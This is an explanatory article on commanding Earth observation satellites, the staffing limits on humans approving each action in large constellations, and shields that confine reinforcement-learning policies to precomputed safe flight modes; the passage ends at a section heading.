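# Limiting autonomous satellites to verified-safe actions as fleets outgrow human supervision

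## How a satellite is commanded and what can disable it

An Earth observation satellite photographs or measures the ground, usually from a few hundred kilometres up. At that height it circles the planet roughly every hour and a half, and for most of each orbit no ground station can reach it. Between contacts, it either follows instructions that people wrote beforehand or lets its own software choose what to do. Companies and agencies increasingly run satellites in fleets, called constellations, and as the fleets grow, software makes more of these choices. A bad choice can be irreversible, because usually no one can reach a satellite that has drained its battery or spun out of control.

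Landsat 9 is a useful example of a satellite's daily operations because its owners publicly explain how they fly it. It photographs the Earth's land surface from a near-polar orbit, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates it together with the older, nearly identical Landsat 8.

### From the plan to the act

According to NASA, staff in an operations centre at its Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland choose which scenes the satellite should collect each day and schedule its instruments to match. They write the schedule into a command load, a set of instructions such as "start collecting data with this imager". A new load goes to the satellite about twice a week, according to USGS's *Landsat Mission Control*.

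Commands reach the satellite through a ground station. USGS lists five for Landsat, in South Dakota, Alaska, Australia, Germany and Svalbard. When the satellite rises above a station's horizon, the antenna tracks it, transmits commands and receives telemetry, which includes readings on the spacecraft's health. A typical pass over the South Dakota antenna lasts 14 minutes from horizon to horizon. After the satellite drops below the horizon, it carries out the rest of the command load without contact with the ground. One orbit takes 99 minutes. Svalbard is far enough north for contact on every orbit, while South Dakota has several passes a day. A technician interviewed in USGS's *Eyes on Earth Episode 129* said two or three contacts per spacecraft per shift is normal.

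Other agencies work in much the same way. *The Sentinels FOS and Its Continous Evolution* (Zornoza, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Space Agency's separate systems for planning, calculating orbits and pointing, and sending commands to its Sentinel satellites, plus a simulator on which staff validate procedures. The radio link can carry single commands or a whole pre-planned schedule, as ESA's *MetOp-SG operations and data flow* explains for a family of weather satellites. Staff can watch a single command take effect during the pass, but they cannot watch most of a schedule as it runs.

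Fourteen minutes is fairly long for a contact. In *KSATlite 10 years*, Merlin writes that a contact often lasts just eight minutes. He writes for a company that rents out ground stations and handles more than 5,500 contacts a day. Mladenov (2020), an operations engineer at ESA, gave students of satellite operations a figure of seven minutes per pass and four passes a day, which adds up to 28 minutes, or about 2% of the day.

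Even when more passes are available, operators may not use them all to send commands. The ocean-watching satellite Sentinel-3 is in view of the Kiruna station in Sweden for about ten minutes on all but four orbits a day, yet normal operations call for only two command passes daily, according to Spaceflight101's *Sentinel-3 Orbit Design & Mission Operations*. Sentinel-6 sends telemetry on each of its 14 to 15 daily passes, but EUMETSAT (2023), the European weather satellite agency, sets aside only two for commands in normal conditions. Operators may therefore learn of a fault within an orbit or two, while scheduled chances to send a command are twelve hours apart on average. This gap comes from routine scheduling, and an agency can ask for extra passes in an emergency. Landsat also has some support from NASA's relay satellites, according to USGS.

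Designers still plan for periods without ground contact. They built Sentinel-3 to run normally for 72 hours without help from the ground, even after one onboard failure, and eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2* lists two weeks of autonomy as a requirement for that mission.

Engineers say a human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, and on the loop when a person watches and can override. Landsat's staff are in the loop while they build a command load. Once the load is running, they are on the loop at best, because an override has to wait for a radio link. Zornoza and colleagues report that ESA is pushing for "lights-off operations" on the newer Sentinels, meaning routine work with no one in the loop.

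### Four dangers

An empty battery is the simplest way to lose a satellite. Solar panels charge the battery in sunlight, and in the Earth's shadow it powers the computer, the radio, the heaters and whatever else is switched on. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub simulate a 330-kilogram imaging satellite in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*. Its essential systems alone draw 20 watts. Their table lists the battery's capacity as 160 watt-seconds, which would last eight seconds, so the unit is presumably meant to be watt-hours. A full battery of 160 watt-hours would last eight hours without sunlight, and less with the camera working.

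A reaction wheel is a heavy flywheel on an electric motor inside the satellite. When the motor spins the wheel faster one way, the satellite's body turns the other way, so a set of wheels can point a camera without burning fuel. Thin air, sunlight and the uneven pull of gravity all twist the satellite slightly, and the wheels have to absorb that twist to keep the camera steady. If $H$ is the angular momentum of body and wheels together, then $dH/dt = \tau_{ext}$, where $\tau_{ext}$ is the torque from outside. The wheel motors do not appear in the equation because they can only move momentum between wheel and body.

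When an outside torque keeps pushing one way, the wheels speed up until they reach their limit and can no longer counter it. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub note that speeds over the limit can make the satellite unstable. Slowing the wheels requires another source of torque, because braking them alone would transfer their momentum to the body and set it turning. In their simulated satellite, thrusters provide this torque. Many real satellites in low orbit instead use electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, which saves fuel but works more slowly. Engineers call the procedure desaturation or momentum dumping.

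Wrong pointing or uncontrolled spinning is dangerous mainly because the solar panels no longer face the Sun, the antenna no longer faces the Earth, and parts that should stay in shade heat up. doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft* lists two deep-space cases. The asteroid probe NEAR tumbled out of control in December 1998 and its operators nearly lost it, and Mars Global Surveyor was lost in November 2006 after a bad orientation towards the Sun overheated its batteries.

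The fourth danger is collision, the only one that comes from another object. Landsat's flight team monitors predicted close approaches and, if the risk is too high, writes a new command load to change the satellite's orbit. USGS says the team typically identifies hazards well in advance but must occasionally respond on short notice.

Ground staff have very different amounts of time to respond to these dangers. A satellite that cannot charge, or that has turned its panels away from the Sun, may survive only hours, which can be less than the wait for the next routine command pass. Wheel speed normally builds up gradually and shows in the telemetry, so staff can schedule a desaturation. A wheel that reaches its limit, however, soon causes a pointing problem, which leaves less time to respond. A collision destroys a satellite instantly, but the warning usually comes early enough for people to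 plan the manoeuvre. Onboard protection therefore matters most for power and pointing, and for collisions mainly when the warning comes late.

### Flight modes and safe mode

Engineers package a satellite's behaviours into flight modes, each triggered by a single instruction, so that nobody has to plan individual motor currents. Within a mode, ordinary control software handles details such as how hard to drive each wheel. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) uses four modes, each running for three minutes at a time: charging, momentum dumping and two kinds of imaging. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub use 35 actions, including 32 that each photograph a particular upcoming target. The other three are charging, momentum dumping and sending data to the ground.

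Entering a mode does not guarantee its result. In the same simulation, charging mode turns the panels to the best angle but generates no power during an eclipse, and an imaging action fails if the satellite is still turning too fast when it passes the target. The modes can also conflict, because the satellite often cannot point its camera at a city and its panels at the Sun at the same time. The order of modes therefore affects safety even when each mode is harmless on its own.

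Safe mode exists purely to keep a spacecraft alive. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines it as a mode in which the spacecraft switches off non-essential parts and holds an orientation that lets it gain more power than it uses, keep a stable temperature and still receive commands. The spacecraft then waits for instructions from the ground. It enters safe mode automatically, and Encyclopedia.pub lists the usual triggers as a system failure, a reading dangerously outside the normal range, or too long without a command from Earth.

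Safe mode, the oldest of the verified fallbacks, is a behaviour that engineers design and test before launch for the satellite to enter whenever something looks wrong. It was already routine in March 1991, when JPL's *Galileo Unexpectedly in Safing Mode* (1991) reported that controllers were working to return a Jupiter probe to normal without yet knowing what had gone wrong. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports that a later Jupiter probe entered safe mode around its 71st close approach to the planet and recovered. But Mars Global Surveyor was in safe mode when its batteries overheated, so the fallback protects a satellite only against the conditions its designers allowed for.

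A satellite in safe mode also takes no pictures, and staff have to find the cause before they restart it. Pujari and colleagues fitted statistical models to a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft and estimated a mean of about 245 days between events and 56 hours to recover from one. Recovery alone therefore takes up roughly 1% of the time. The whole outage is longer because it includes the wait before anyone on the ground notices the fault. The 56-hour figure should not be applied to Landsat, because satellites in low orbit talk to the ground far more often than probes on the way to Mars and probably recover faster. But people still have to investigate and restart the satellite, so one that went into safe mode at every doubtful moment would be safe but do little useful work.

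### Sequences, rules and learned policies

Traditionally, a fixed command sequence like Landsat's load determines a satellite's next flight mode, with people making every choice in advance. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's term for this, automation, and contrasts it with autonomy, the capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of outside control. A fixed sequence is easy to inspect, but if clouds cover the target or the battery is lower than the planners expected, the satellite keeps following it unless a fault response interrupts.

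Hand-written rules base each action on the satellite's present state. Under a simple set of rules, a satellite might charge its battery if the charge is below 30%, otherwise desaturate its wheels if they are above 70% of their limit, and otherwise photograph the most valuable target in view. Engineers can read and debate such rules, but the rules become clumsy when the right choice depends on many factors at once, such as the time to the next eclipse, the free data storage and the value of 32 upcoming targets.

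Formally, a policy is any rule that chooses the satellite's next action based on what it has observed, so the three lines above are a policy. In current research, the word usually means a neural network that has learned such a rule from experience. These networks can be small. Reed and colleagues trained one with two hidden layers of ten units each.

The training method is reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. In a simulator, the network receives the satellite's state, chooses a mode and gets a reward, a number that is higher when something useful happened, such as a sharp picture of the right target. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the choices that led to more reward more likely, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands or millions of steps. The goal is the policy $\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\sum R(s,a)]$, where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for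 taking action $a$ in state $s$, the sum covers a whole run, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random conditions, such as target locations and the battery's starting charge.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the formula's weak point for safety, because it averages over runs and sets no limit on how bad a single run may be. Suppose one policy takes 10 pictures in every run, while another takes 12 in 96 runs out of 100 and loses the satellite without a picture in the other four. The second policy scores higher, with an average of about 11.5 pictures, but the company flies each satellite only once and can't average its loss over a hundred runs.

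Reed and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a policy only to photograph a target and tested it in 1,000 simulated five-hour runs. The policy photographed the target in 99.6% of the runs. But in 27.1% it let the battery charge fall below 20% or the wheels exceed 80% of their maximum speed, and in 3.4% the spacecraft failed.

Writing the safety limits into the reward helped a great deal. The retrained policy still succeeded in 99.0% of runs, broke a limit in 3.5% and lost no spacecraft. But zero losses in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 0.3% per run, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. A year holds about 1,750 runs of that length, so one satellite could fail about five times a year at that rate. The test also does not cover conditions that the simulator leaves out.

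Engineers have therefore looked for safety that does not depend on how well the policy was trained. A shield stores a list of the flight modes that count as safe in each state. Engineers compute this list in advance from a simplified model of the satellite. If the policy picks a mode that is not on the list, the shield replaces it with another. A safety filter handles continuous commands such as thrust or torque, which have too many possible values to list. It checks each command before the satellite carries it out and changes any that would break a limit.

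## Why operators cannot approve every action in a large fleet

If a person could check each of a satellite's choices before it acted, nobody would need a shield or a safety filter. Landsat's staff come fairly close to this by deciding in advance what the satellite will do. The same care takes far more work when a company flies hundreds of satellites and each one picks its next flight mode every few minutes.

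### The cost of approving everything

Reed and colleagues simulated a satellite that picks a flight mode every three minutes, or 480 times a day. A hundred such satellites would make 48,000 choices a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check the battery charge, wheel speeds and next eclipse before approving each choice, reviewing one day's choices would take 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts.

Filling 50 shifts every day takes more than 50 employees, because people have weekends, holidays and sick leave. *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (Pizzuto and Ziegler, 2024) assumes at least 5.4 full-time employees for each post staffed around the clock. Four hundred hours a day is just under 17 such posts, so the fleet would need about 90 people, nearly one per satellite, just to approve flight modes.

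If each satellite needs $t$ minutes of attention every $T$ minutes, one person can serve at most $T/t$ satellites, which here is $3/0.5 = 6$. Roboticists call this number the fan-out. Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit* quotes the engineering professor Phillip Cunio, who gives the example of one operator with five or ten camera drones.

Six satellites would keep that person busy every second of the shift, and people start to perform badly well before that. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once a person is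 busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, our approver could handle about four satellites, and a fleet of a hundred would need nearly 130 employees. These figures are rough because redirecting missiles is a different job from approving flight modes.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as an action. Kroboth's *Mission Assurance for Large Constellations Operations* (2026) lists about 50,000 commands per satellite per day for OneWeb, a fleet of 654 internet satellites that Eutelsat runs in low orbit. At 30 seconds each, one satellite's daily commands would take 417 hours to approve, slightly more than the flight modes of our whole imaginary fleet. Kroboth counts about 40,000 of these as service commands, which presumably nobody would want to approve one by one. A company can also reduce the number of approvals by including more in each flight mode.

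### How many people fleets employ

If approving each action takes so much staff time, large fleets should employ fewer people per satellite than small ones. The published figures mostly support this, but they are patchy and come almost entirely from companies.

Eutelsat's two fleets make the most useful comparison, because Kroboth gives figures for both at the same date. About 70 people run the 654 satellites in low orbit, while about 60 run the 34 in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Each person on the low-orbit team therefore covers roughly 16 times as many satellites. Fleet size probably doesn't explain all of this difference, since the low-orbit OneWeb satellites were built to a common design and the two fleets do different work.

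Planet, which photographs the Earth with small satellites called Doves and larger, higher-resolution ones called SkySats, has reduced its human monitoring over time. *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites* (McGill, 2022) describes how operators at first worked in pairs, day and night, watching the logs and telemetry of every SkySat contact. Planet later dropped the night shifts. For the roughly 200 Doves, daily monitoring fell from about four hours to about 30 minutes, or nine seconds per satellite.

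Flores Pozo and Fukuzato (2018) wrote in *Too many satellites to operate?* that eight engineers ran the Dove fleet, which made more than 2,000 passes over ground stations a day. If a pass lasts eight minutes, watching every pass would take about 267 hours of work a day, or 33 eight-hour shifts, and twice as many if engineers worked in pairs. The engineers instead compared satellites from the same launch group and looked for any that behaved differently.

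ASCEND's speaker biography *John Guiney* gives an earlier figure for OneWeb of more than 100 people, when the fleet had 428 satellites.

| Fleet and date | Staff | Satellites | Satellites per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkySat, 2013 | not given | not given | 0.13 | Pizzuto and Ziegler, citing Planet |
| SkySat, 2018 | not given | not given | 1.25 | Pizzuto and Ziegler, citing Planet |
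| Dove, 2018 | 8 | over 200 launched, not all necessarily working | about 25 | Flores Pozo and Fukuzato |
| OneWeb, about 2022 | over 100 | 428 | about 4 | ASCEND |
| OneWeb, 2026 | about 70 | 654 | about 9 | Kroboth |
| Eutelsat geostationary, 2026 | about 60 | 34 | about 0.6 | Kroboth |

These rows are not comparable enough to show a trend. Guiney's organisation also developed the control centre's hardware and software, so his 100 people may include staff whom Kroboth leaves out. The Dove team may exclude people who maintain the ground stations or write the software. A SkySat also has a more complicated job than a Dove.

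Pizzuto and Ziegler tried to build a proper series of staff-to-satellite ratios and ran into the same trouble, because companies seldom publish the size of their operations teams. For Iridium, a fleet of telephone satellites, they had to estimate the staff from descriptions of shifts. Their data for another fleet, which they don't name, are projections from before launch. They also made an estimate for the Doves but discarded it, partly because two of Planet's own papers conflicted. So no consistent series exists, and the figures above include no agency. Hobbs and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement as a control room of operators for each spacecraft, but give no headcount. Poole argues in a US Air Force journal that human-in-the-loop control can't manage fleets of thousands without far more staff and money. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Spire, another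 satellite company, advertises in its *Constellation Management Platform* that one person can manage more than 100 satellites. This is a sales claim and doesn't show how many people Spire employs.

Growth can also raise the workload for a while. Pizzuto and Ziegler combined their staffing estimates with the launch records of existing fleets to model a navigation fleet of 330 satellites. If the owner launched at OneWeb's pace, it would need 284 operators after one year, 92 after three and 26 after ten. At Iridium's slower pace, it would need 63 after one year and also 26 after ten. These estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to very few data points, so the ten-year figure is not very reliable. But the model shows that the number of operators needed per satellite depends on more than fleet size, because new satellites add work and the company needs time to automate it.

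Kroboth reports that on a typical night or weekend, OneWeb has a mission director and one operations engineer on shift, with two more engineers on standby. If each of OneWeb's 654 satellites chose a flight mode every three minutes, the two people on shift would face between three and four choices a second.

### Limits that more staff cannot remove

Even if the company hired everyone it needed, it could reach each satellite only part of the time. With Mladenov's figure of 28 minutes of contact a day, a satellite that chooses every three minutes makes about nine of its 480 daily choices while in contact with the ground. Landsat gets more contact, but even one long pass on every orbit covers only about 14% of the time. Staff would have to approve the remaining choices in advance, based on predictions of the battery charge and the view of the target.

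Relay satellites, or radio links between the satellites of a fleet, can close much of this gap, so operators can approve actions more often. They require extra equipment and do not reduce the 400 hours of work.

People may be too slow even when the link works. Eutelsat wants each OneWeb satellite to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows 4.4 hours of downtime a year. Kroboth puts the average recovery involving a person at 12 hours, nearly three years' worth of allowed downtime, so the company can meet its target only if software prevents or repairs most faults.

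More approvers would not necessarily catch more mistakes either. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching for engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. The volunteers caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. In a further experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the engine gauges noticed the failures easily.

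This is a problem for any plan in which a person approves a stream of choices that are nearly always right. An operator who has approved 5,000 sensible flight modes in a row will probably approve the next one too. The experiment used a laboratory task, so we can't assume the 33% figure holds for satellites. But the operators of a reliable fleet would be in much the same position as the volunteers who did badly.

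Hobbs and colleagues review this research and explain that too much trust leads people to rely on automation where it doesn't work, while too little leads them to reject automation that does. A pilot in one study they cite thought a single mistake would make pilots switch a system off. They also cite findings that frequent false alarms lead pilots to disable critical warnings. If a safeguard asks for approval too often, an operator could therefore end up clicking "yes" without looking or turning it off.

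Human intervention can add danger. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, interviewed five people from five aerospace companies in November 2023. One said their company had given people an abort command to increase trust in the system, although using it at the wrong moment could make the operation riskier. Another worried that operators might take the controls and burn all the propellant. Five interviews can't show how common such problems are, but the abort example matters for safety design because stopping a satellite is safe only if it stops in a safe state.

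### Approving schedules and automating on the ground

The best objection to this arithmetic is that a sensible company would approve a schedule for each satellite instead of approving flight modes one at a time. If a person spends ten minutes on each satellite's plan for the day, a hundred satellites take about 17 hours, or roughly two shifts. A company could afford that, and Landsat's staff already do something similar.

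Ten minutes for 480 choices leaves little more than a second per choice, so the operator can't check them properly. Software has to simulate the battery and the wheels through the whole day and report any violation, and the operator approves its summary. This can still work very well, because the simulation runs before anything reaches the satellite, which leaves time to rewrite the plan if it finds a problem.

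Automation that responds to faults can also run on the ground. McGill describes a set of scripts that run during a satellite's pass and check for readings outside their limits. If the scripts find one known problem and more than two minutes of the pass remain, they switch the affected part off and on again. If that fails, or if they find several problems at once, they command safe mode. The scripts use no neural network, and an engineer can read every step.

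Planning on the ground has other advantages. Wang's *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) compares ways of arranging AI for satellites and rates centralised ground systems as the most mature and the easiest to deploy and verify, but with very long delays. Cunio told Durrett that processors in orbit are usually several generations behind the best ones on Earth. Wang notes that radiation can also flip bits in a satellite's memory and corrupt a result without causing a crash. A planner on the ground avoids both problems and can see the whole fleet at once. Spire, for instance, plans the work of more than 100 satellites and 29 ground stations with a program called the Optimizer, according to Cappaert's *Constellation Modeling, Performance Prediction, and Operations Management for the Spire Constellation*.

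Whether the ground is fast enough depends on a simple condition:

$$t_{down} + t_{decide} + t_{up} < t_{deadline}$$

Here $t_{down}$ is the wait until the satellite can report what has happened, $t_{decide}$ is the time the ground needs to respond, and $t_{up}$ is the wait until the ground can send the new command. The deadline is when the opportunity passes or the damage occurs. Planet's scripts reduce the left side by deciding within the same pass, which makes $t_{up}$ nearly zero, but they cannot shorten $t_{down}$.

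Many satellites do work that is mostly known well ahead, so an approved schedule and a reliable safe mode may be all they need. The Doves photograph the Earth's whole landmass every day, so there is less need to choose targets on the spot. OneWeb's control system receives communications plans that each cover 32 hours.

Clouds are harder for ground planners to account for, because a weather forecast made hours earlier won't show exactly where the gaps are. A satellite with a 99-minute orbit moves over the ground at about 6.7 kilometres a second. If its forward-looking sensor detects a cloud over a target 500 kilometres ahead, the satellite has about 75 seconds to pick another target. When it is out of contact with a ground station, only software on board can make that choice.

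New customer requests are only a limited reason to make decisions onboard. A request starts on the ground, so it has to wait for a contact whether the planner is on the ground or on the satellite. A ground planner with recent telemetry can send a finished new schedule during that contact. An onboard planner helps when the telemetry is old, because it can schedule the request using the satellite's actual battery charge. It helps more when another satellite can relay the request between ground contacts.

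Some events begin in space and leave operators no time to approve a response. John Horack, who helped build NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, told Durrett about an automated network that warned other spacecraft when the observatory detected a burst of gamma rays. Some of those spacecraft then turned their telescopes towards the burst without waiting for people. These observations could not have been scheduled because nobody knew when or where the next burst would come.

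So there are good reasons to make some decisions on board. Fleet size alone is a reason to automate, but it doesn't show that the automation should be learned. For example, Pizzuto and Ziegler report that Iridium's engineers wrote more than 600 ordinary scripts for planning and orbit analysis and cut routine effort by 90% over about six years. They had done this by 2003, long before anyone proposed running a satellite with deep reinforcement learning.

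Papers on learned control sometimes don't explain why a learned policy is preferable to a script. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024) argues that autonomous control is needed because the growing number of spacecraft burdens operators, and it presents reinforcement learning as one method. That burden is a reason to automate, but not a reason to choose reinforcement learning over a script. A learned policy is worth using only if it chooses better than hand-written rules, and by enough to justify the extra work of making it safe.

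Autonomy also has to repay its cost. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees complained that "you're spending $100 to save a nickel." Others thought it worth developing only for use across several missions or at large scale. Large fleets meet that condition most easily, since a company can write the software once and use it on hundreds of satellites.

### Levels of autonomy

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a satellite that follows a stored timetable to one that plans its own activities. *Space Segment Operability*, a standard for European space projects from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), distinguishes four levels of autonomy in carrying out a mission.

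| Level | What the satellite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows control from the ground, with limited onboard functions for safety | Staff send each routine command during a pass |
| E2 | Carries out a schedule that the ground prepared | Landsat's command load |
| E3 | Adapts to events by running procedures on board | A rule that starts charging when the battery falls below 30% |
| E4 | Receives goals and replans its own operations to meet them | A satellite that gets a list of targets and works out when to photograph each |

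The standard grades the response to failures separately. At level F1, the satellite detects a fault, puts itself into a safe state and reports to the ground. At F2, it also reconfigures itself and resumes normal work. A satellite can therefore have little freedom in its daily work and a lot in an emergency, or the reverse. The policies simulated by Reed and colleagues and by Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub would fall around E3 or E4, with or without a shield, because they choose modes or targets based on the satellite's present state.

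Hobbs and colleagues compare scales from other industries. The best-known one, for cars, runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. This suits satellites badly because a satellite cannot reach an operator between contacts and must rely on a fallback such as safe mode. They also describe an aviation scale that is closer to the European approach. It uses similar levels but applies them separately to a pilot's tasks, such as navigating, communicating and managing faults.

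These levels describe how people and software divide the work, not how safe the satellite is. An E4 satellite with bad software is more dangerous than an E2 satellite with a good schedule.

### What people decide instead

People still make many decisions after they stop approving individual actions. Smith and colleagues' interviewees expected operators to set high-level objectives and to take over after unexpected failures. Horack described satellites acting within an "envelope" set by people on the ground. For an imaging fleet, the objectives might be a list of targets with a value for each, and the envelope would include a minimum battery charge and a maximum wheel speed. These decisions cover thousands of later actions, and staff can spend hours or weeks on them.

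Exceptions need faster attention, and there can be many of them. OneWeb's control system runs about 50,000 procedures a day, of which 97.7% succeed. That leaves about 1,150 failures a day, or 48 an hour. If the two people on the night shift had to review them all, each would get one every two and a half minutes. So software has to retry or repair most failures as well, and send people only the ones it can't handle. Kroboth lists automated repair among OneWeb's methods, along with about 280 quick-reaction handbooks.

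Cunio suggests sizing the team for the moment when the most satellites need help at short notice. An average hour is the wrong basis for staffing because satellites with the same design and software share weaknesses, so their faults may well arrive together. A team that easily handles one broken satellite a day could be overwhelmed if the same bug put 200 into safe mode within an hour.

Some exceptions involve other organisations. SpaceX told the US communications regulator in a filing that its Starlink satellites had made more than 200,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in one reporting period. The company still keeps people on call day and night so that other satellite owners can reach them about a close approach, according to Starlink's *Satellite Operators*.

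Staff can also review actions afterwards. One person could check a random 1% of our fleet's 48,000 daily choices in four hours. This would show whether a policy often wastes battery charge, but it would probably miss a rare, fatal choice and would come too late to stop one. Cunio also wants satellites to keep as full a record of their decisions as possible, so that investigators can work out what led to a bad one.

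Changes to the software or to the list of permitted actions have the widest consequences, because a mistake in them can endanger every satellite that receives them, while a wrong flight mode endangers one satellite for a few minutes. Kroboth admits that testing every combination of circumstances isn't realistic at OneWeb's scale, so the company makes sure that a mistake reaches few satellites before somebody notices it.

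Engineers at OneWeb first test a change in a development environment, then on a simulator that runs the real flight software, and then on a physical flight computer on the ground. Next they try it in orbit on satellites that don't serve customers, of which the company has about 50, and then on its spare and calibration satellites. They apply it to satellites in service only after these tests, starting with one satellite, then one in each of the fleet's 12 orbital planes, and then one whole plane. Each plane has a different angle to the Sun, and so different power and temperatures, which means a procedure that is harmless in one plane might drain a battery in another.

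Human approval makes most sense here in a large fleet, because staff have time to think and run tests first, and each decision covers many actions. The same caution should apply to a shield's list. If the list wrongly includes a dangerous mode, the shield will allow that mode every time, on every satellite that carries the list, with no operator watching.

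## How a list of safe actions is computed

Reed and colleagues calculate a shield's list of permitted flight modes from a written safety rule and several million simulations, instead of having engineers fill it in by judgement. A reviewer can therefore trace why a particular mode is or isn't on the list.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the shield, a component that Bloem and others had designed to keep control systems within their specifications, for a policy that learns by trial and error. Harris and Schaub (2020) applied the idea to spacecraft in *Spacecraft Command and Control with Safety Guarantees using Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, the satellite in that study scanned the ground directly beneath it, and the shield protected its battery and reaction wheels. Nazmy and colleagues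 later added a limit on how fast the satellite turns. Reed and colleagues report that experts chose the probabilities in Nazmy's model by intuition, which limited what the shield could guarantee. Reed's team used simulations to obtain the probabilities instead.

### Writing the rule

Reed and colleagues' rule is that the battery charge must never fall below 20% and the reaction wheels must never exceed 80% of their maximum speed. They write it in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. Let $p_1$ be true whenever the charge is below 20%, and $p_2$ whenever the wheel speed is above 80%. The rule is then

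$$\varphi_S = \mathcal{G}\,\neg(p_1 \lor p_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ ("globally") means "at every step", $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". In words, at every step neither the battery nor the wheels are past their limit.

The notation adds little to a rule this simple, but it helps when timing matters. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank whose valve wears out if it switches too often, so it has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. With $\mathcal{X}$ for "at the next step", half of that rule reads

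$$\mathcal{G}\big((open \land \mathcal{X}\,close) \rightarrow \mathcal{XX}\,close \land \mathcal{XXX}\,close\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. An engineer could write the same kind of rule for a camera that has to cool down after use.

Software then turns the rule into an automaton, which tracks whether the system has obeyed the rule so far. The battery and wheel rule needs only two memory states, "kept" and "broken". The tank's automaton also has to count the seconds since the valve last moved. Alechina and Logan warn in their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, that an automaton's size can grow double exponentially with the length of the rule, which is a good reason to keep rules short.

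A shield works for rules that a satellite breaks at a definite moment. With a task like "photograph the target eventually", it isn't obvious when the shield should step in, because no stretch of flight, however long, proves that the satellite will never take the photograph. Reed and colleagues write such tasks in temporal logic too, with $\mathcal{F}$ for "eventually". One task is to take a picture while the pointing error is under 0.008 radians and the satellite is turning at less than 0.002 radians per second. They use the task's formula only to calculate the policy's reward, and build the shield from the safety rule alone. The list of safe actions therefore doesn't depend on the policy, and a company could retrain the policy without computing a new list.

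Reed and colleagues set both limits well short of the point where the spacecraft would be lost. A satellite with 19% charge has broken a limit but still works, so far more of their unshielded runs broke a limit than ended in the loss of the spacecraft.

### Building the safety model

A realistic satellite simulation can track thousands of quantities, far too many to compute a list of safe actions for every combination of their values. Reed and colleagues keep only three: battery charge, wheel speed and how fast the body is turning. They divide each into brackets, and the combinations of brackets give 100 states. For instance, five brackets for charge, five for wheel speed and four for turning rate would give 100. Some bracket edges must fall exactly on the 20% and 80% limits, so that no state includes both values that satisfy the rule and values that break it.

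The safety model consists of these states, the flight modes, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It is a Markov decision process, so the probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen mode.

To estimate the probabilities, Reed and colleagues use Basilisk, a simulator of spacecraft physics. They pick a state and a mode, start the simulated satellite with values from the right brackets, and choose everything else at random, including its orientation. They let the mode run and record the state in which the satellite ends up. After 10,000 repetitions, the estimate is simply a proportion:

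$$P(s' \mid s,a) \approx \frac{\text{runs that end in } s'}{10{,}000}$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $a$ the mode and $s'$ the final state. With 100 states and four modes, this takes four million simulations. Each mode lasts three minutes, so the simulations cover about 23 years of flight.

Ten thousand runs leave a small sampling error. If the true probability is 5%, the estimate will usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of it. This error matters when a mode is close to the risk limit. If the limit is 5% and the estimate is 4.9%, the shield permits the mode, although the true risk could be 5.3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by computing the shield from the worst probabilities that are still consistent with the samples. The guarantee then holds with high confidence even though the exact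 probabilities are unknown. The list is stricter as a result, but it loosens as engineers collect more samples.

More runs don't correct for coarse brackets. If one bracket covers charges from 20% to 40%, a satellite at 21% has the same permitted modes as one at 39%, though the first is much closer to breaking the rule.

The satellite itself only has to measure three quantities, find the matching state and look up the permitted modes. The list has 400 yes-or-no entries, one for each pair of state and mode, and would fit in 50 bytes.

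### A battery with four states

An invented satellite with only two modes makes the calculation easy to follow. Its battery can be High, Medium, Low or Empty, and Empty breaks the safety rule. Each mode lasts one step, with these results:

| Battery | After imaging | After charging |
|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High |
| Medium | Low (0.98) or Empty (0.02) | High |
| Low | Low (0.40) or Empty (0.60) | Medium (0.85) or Empty (0.15) |

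Charging can fail at Low because the satellite may be in the Earth's shadow or take too long to turn its panels towards the Sun. The shield must either allow or block taking a picture at Medium. The immediate risk is only 2%, but taking the picture nearly always leaves the battery at Low, where both modes are dangerous.

### Shields that allow no risk

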